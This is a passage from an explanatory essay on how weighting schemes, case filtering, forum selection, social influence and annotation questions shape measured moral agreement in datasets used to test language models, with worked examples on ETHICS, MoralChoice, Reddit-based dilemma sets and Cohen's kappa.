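In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) developed a method that always gives every item some weight. They designed it mainly for tests made up of many tasks, but also mention questionnaires about political opinions. Each item has a position in a space where similar items are close together. Every point within a chosen distance of at least one item counts as one vote, which is split equally among the items within that distance of the point.

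Suppose three questions are at positions 0, 0.2 and 5 on a line, and the chosen distance is 1. The two close questions share most of their votes, so each gets 26% of the weight, while the distant one gets 48%. If people agree about the close questions and disagree about the distant one, the weighted share of agreement is 52%. It would be 67% if all three questions had equal weight, and 50% if the question at 0.2 were left out.

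Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to supply the distances between items, but they point out that equal weights also involve assumptions about similarity. Giving every question the same weight could mean, for example, assuming that all the questions are equally different from one another. A researcher who uses equal weights to avoid judging similarity may therefore be making a less plausible judgement about it.

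### The question behind each weighting

Each weighting has its own question and its own assumptions:

| Weighting | Question | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| One per type | What proportion of the items on this list do people agree about? | The list divides situations in a sensible way |
| Frequency | How often do people encounter situations that they would judge alike? | What counts as one occurrence, and which people and period to include |
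| Stakes | How much of what is at stake depends on matters people agree about? | Who matters morally, and how to compare different harms |
| Similarity | How much of the variety of moral situations do people agree about? | How similar any two situations are, and sometimes how common they are |

Gert's remarks about the situations in which people make decisions fit weighting by frequency best. Someone who replies that abortion and war matter more than thousands of broken lunch appointments is weighting by stakes. Both could be right, because people might agree about almost everything they do in a day and still disagree about the decisions that affect the most lives.

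## How the selection of cases sets agreement rates in AI datasets

Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need lists of moral cases with people's answers attached. To make one, they find cases, discard some, and ask people a question about the rest. Each step affects how much people agree about the cases in the finished list.

### Removing the cases people disagree about

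*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples about justice, virtues, duties, well-being and commonsense morality. The dataset tests whether models can predict judgements that most people share, so it leaves out ambiguous dilemmas.

For the short commonsense cases, paid online workers each wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The researchers excluded divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Several workers then labelled each example again, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They took the longer cases from Reddit and filtered those too.

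Suppose workers write 1,000 scenarios and agree about 700 of them. Discarding the other 300 raises the agreement rate from 70% to 100%. If they had agreed about only 200, discarding the other 800 would also have raised the rate to 100%. The agreement rate in the finished dataset therefore doesn't measure how much people agree. The proportion discarded would be more informative, although the workers were already trying to avoid unclear cases.

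Such a filter is also unreliable when few people check each scenario. If three people have to agree, a scenario that divides the public evenly will pass 25% of the time, and one on which 90% of the public agree will fail 27% of the time.

ETHICS treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might break in to rescue someone, because readers are supposed to assume ordinary circumstances. That assumption hides little disagreement in this case, since people would probably agree about the firefighter too. But a short description such as "I lied to my grandmother" could leave out the circumstances that people argue about.

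Some acts also count more than once. In the virtue section of ETHICS, each scenario comes with five character traits, and a model must judge whether each one fits. The scenario of a woman who knowingly leaves a shop with too much change therefore counts as five examples, one each for "prudent", "wise", "awkward", "dishonest" and "resentful".

Researchers can instead keep the contested cases and label them. MoralChoice, which Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023, separated low-ambiguity scenarios from high-ambiguity ones. Researchers can then report a result for each group, but any combined figure still depends on the mix of scenarios in the dataset.

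### Keeping every verdict

More recent work has moved towards using real dilemmas and recording how people divide over them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) objected that many earlier tests used stylized or synthetic dilemmas unlike the questions people bring to chatbots. They built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

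The researchers began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. A language model rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, so that the models under test would be less likely to draw on memorised text from the original discussion. The researchers then kept only the 1,618 rewritten posts (7.2%) that the same model did not classify as forum content in any of three checks. These dilemmas had 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each.

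Each dilemma has a consensus score from 0.5, when people are evenly divided, to 1, when they all agree. Russo and colleagues sorted the scores into five bands of equal width, and each band contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. The share of dilemmas that count as agreed is therefore about 20% if the threshold is 0.9, 40% if it is 0.8 and 60% if it is 0.7. Russo and colleagues do not explain why the bands contain almost equal numbers of dilemmas. Unselected posts would probably not divide this evenly, so these percentages are poor evidence of how often people on the forum agree.

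The researchers asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts. They compared the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the percentage from each model. If 70% of the human verdicts and 90% of a model's verdicts were "acceptable", the difference would be 20 percentage points.

The best single models, from OpenAI's GPT family, differed from people by 25 points on average. Combining answers from all the models reduced the difference to 22 points. The models were closest to people on cases where at least 90% of people agreed. On cases where people were almost evenly divided, the difference was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the combined answers.

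Some of this pattern comes from the measure. A model that always gave the majority verdict would differ from people by the size of the minority, which is 5 points when 95% agree and 45 points when 55% agree. Its average difference would be about 25 points on a dataset spread evenly between 50% and 100% consensus, the same as for the GPT models. Russo and colleagues say that models often gave the same answer nearly every time, which can produce a large difference on a divided dilemma even when the model chose the more popular side.

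When the researchers told models which values people tend to mention on a given topic, the average difference fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may give different results.

### How the mix of cases changes a model's score

Many tests give a model one overall score, the percentage of cases in which its verdict matches most people's. In an invented example, model A matches most people on 95% of the cases people agree on and 60% of contested ones, while model B matches them on 90% and 75%, respectively.

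| Proportion of cases that are agreed | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 86.25% | 86.25% |
| 30% | 70.5% | 79.5% |

For example, suppose model A scores 95% on agreed cases and 60% on disputed ones. On a set where nine-tenths of the cases are agreed, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. On a set where three-tenths are agreed, it scores 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. A looks better than model B on the first set and worse on the second, although neither model has changed. Someone who saw only A's two scores might conclude that its moral judgement had got worse.

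Reporting the two rates separately, as MoralChoice's division allows, avoids this problem. But it requires a threshold for which cases count as agreed, and moving that threshold changes both rates.

### Why online dilemmas are harder than ordinary life

People rarely ask strangers for a verdict when the answer is obvious. Russo and colleagues give the example of stealing candy from a toddler, which most people already know is wrong. A forum for moral questions therefore collects cases in which someone was unsure or someone else objected. The phone survey that asked people about the past hour did not select cases this way.

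People's choices about which situations to post could change the agreement rate a lot. Suppose people in a town experience 10,000 moral situations, of which 9,900 are agreed and 100 are contested. If they post 10 of the agreed situations and 30 of the contested ones on a forum, the share agreed is 25% on the forum and 99% in the town. Anyone who knew how often people post each kind of situation could correct for this by giving each agreed post a weight of 990 and each contested post a weight of 100/30, but nobody knows the real posting rates.

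Not every post is a hard case, since some people want reassurance and others have misjudged how their behaviour looks. But this selection is a good reason not to treat division on the forum as typical of daily life. Scruples, an earlier dataset from the same forum, contains 625,000 judgements of 32,000 dilemmas. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that dataset were often divided.

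Chen and colleagues then selected for disagreement a second time. They started with 102,998 posts, kept those with at least 50 verdicts, and dropped rare topics and distressing ones such as death, race and sex. They measured controversy as the proportion of verdicts on the less popular side, from 0 for full consensus to 0.5 for an even split. From the remaining posts they randomly chose 105 with controversy between 0.3 and 0.5, and only 30 with less. With a 70% threshold for agreement, these choices set the dataset's agreement rate at 30/135, or 22%. The selection suited their aim of finding out when people reconsider, just as Boespflug's choice of contentious issues suited the aim of his surveys of philosophers.

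The two studies of the forum also sorted verdicts differently. Commenters can say that only the poster is at fault, that everyone is, that only the other side is, or that nobody is. Chen and colleagues combined the first two verdicts into one category and the last two into another, while Russo and colleagues kept only the first and third. If 45 of 100 commenters blame only the poster, 20 blame everyone and 35 blame only the other side, the most common verdict has 45% support with all the options separate, 65% under Chen and colleagues' method and 56% under Russo and colleagues'. The choice of method would seldom matter in Russo and colleagues' data, where the two verdicts they kept made up 98.6% of comments.

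### How other people's verdicts affect agreement

The experiment by Chen and colleagues raises another doubt about verdicts from a public forum, that people may influence one another. They recruited 2,159 adults, each of whom judged two of the 135 dilemmas and stated how confident they were. Participants were shown how Reddit users had divided, how certain the users on each side seemed, both, or neither, but no arguments. They then gave their verdict and confidence again.

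A judgement counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident. The last column covers only people whose confidence could still increase.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
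| How verdicts were divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

People who saw only how verdicts were divided weakened their judgements in 27.3% of cases when they were in the minority and 7.9% when they were in the majority. When people saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move towards the more certain side. When they saw both kinds of information, they still weakened their judgements less when their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect.

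Forum users can read earlier comments before commenting, so their verdicts may be less independent than answers to a private survey. If people in the minority are more likely to waver, a thread could end with more agreement than its readers would have reached separately. The experiment does not show how large this effect is on Reddit, and it measured only immediate changes. When measuring certainty, Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to concentrate on the majority verdict. For the same reason, estimates of agreement based on votes would probably be higher than those based on comments.

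### What annotators have to answer

The same cases can also produce very different levels of agreement depending on the question asked. In the justice part of ETHICS, workers judged whether a reason for treating someone differently was "reasonable", meaning they could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person giving it. Two people can agree that a reason passes this test even if only one of them accepts it.

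*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) provides a direct comparison. It mainly studies whether models treat people differently when a puzzle conceals their gender and race, but three annotators first judged 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is also a close friend bullying students, and must choose whether to stay silent or report it. The annotators chose an option from the description alone, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also said which option was better for the person described, in this case the friend.

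| Question | Raw agreement between pairs | Kappa between pairs | Unanimous dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be done, from the description alone? | 65%, 65%, 68% | 0.30–0.36 | 49 |
| What should be done, after reading the consequences? | 66%, 69%, 69% | 0.33–0.38 | 52 |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94%, 96%, 98% | 0.88–0.96 | 94 |

The last column is calculated from the raw agreement between pairs of annotators. Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs match on a unanimous dilemma, and one pair matches when the annotators split two to one. The first question had 65 + 65 + 68 = 198 matches. If the annotators had split on every dilemma, there would have been 100 matches. Each unanimous dilemma adds two more, so (198 − 100) / 2 = 49 dilemmas were unanimous.

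All three annotators agreed on the first decision in 49% of cases and on what is better for the person in 94%. Silence would clearly be better for the bullying friend, but this does not settle what the teacher should do. Shafiei and colleagues report that in 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them.

Only three more dilemmas became unanimous after the annotators read the consequences. This is weak evidence against Gert's view that most moral disagreement is about facts, because there were only three annotators, they had already made a decision, and the added facts were brief.

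Low agreement also affects how to interpret a model's score. On the first question, annotators matched the majority decision 83% of the time on average, partly because each annotator's own vote counted towards it. The 14 models that Shafiei and colleagues tested matched it between 62% and 88% of the time. A score of 80% is therefore close to a typical annotator's on this dataset, but it would be much less impressive on a dataset that contained only cases on which annotators agreed.

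### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the proportion of cases in which two people give the same answer. Some of these matches could happen by chance. Two people who each choose between two options by tossing a coin will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two people answered independently, each choosing each option as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. With chance agreement of 50%, raw agreement of 65% gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.30, and raw agreement of 98% gives 0.96. Shafiei and colleagues report the same values.

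Kappa can be very low when people agree on nearly everything. Suppose two people judge 100 acts and each calls 95 of them wrong and five acceptable, but they choose different acts as acceptable. They agree on 90 acts, so raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. Raw agreement better measures how often these two people give the same verdict, while kappa is more useful for finding out whether they pick out the same exceptions.

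The selection of cases affects chance-corrected agreement as well as raw agreement. Suppose two annotators have 65% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.30 on a set of 100 dilemmas. Someone then adds 100 easy dilemmas, on which the annotators always agree and choose each of the two options half the time. Raw agreement rises to 165/200, or 82.5%, and kappa rises to 0.65, although the annotators' answers to the original dilemmas have not changed.
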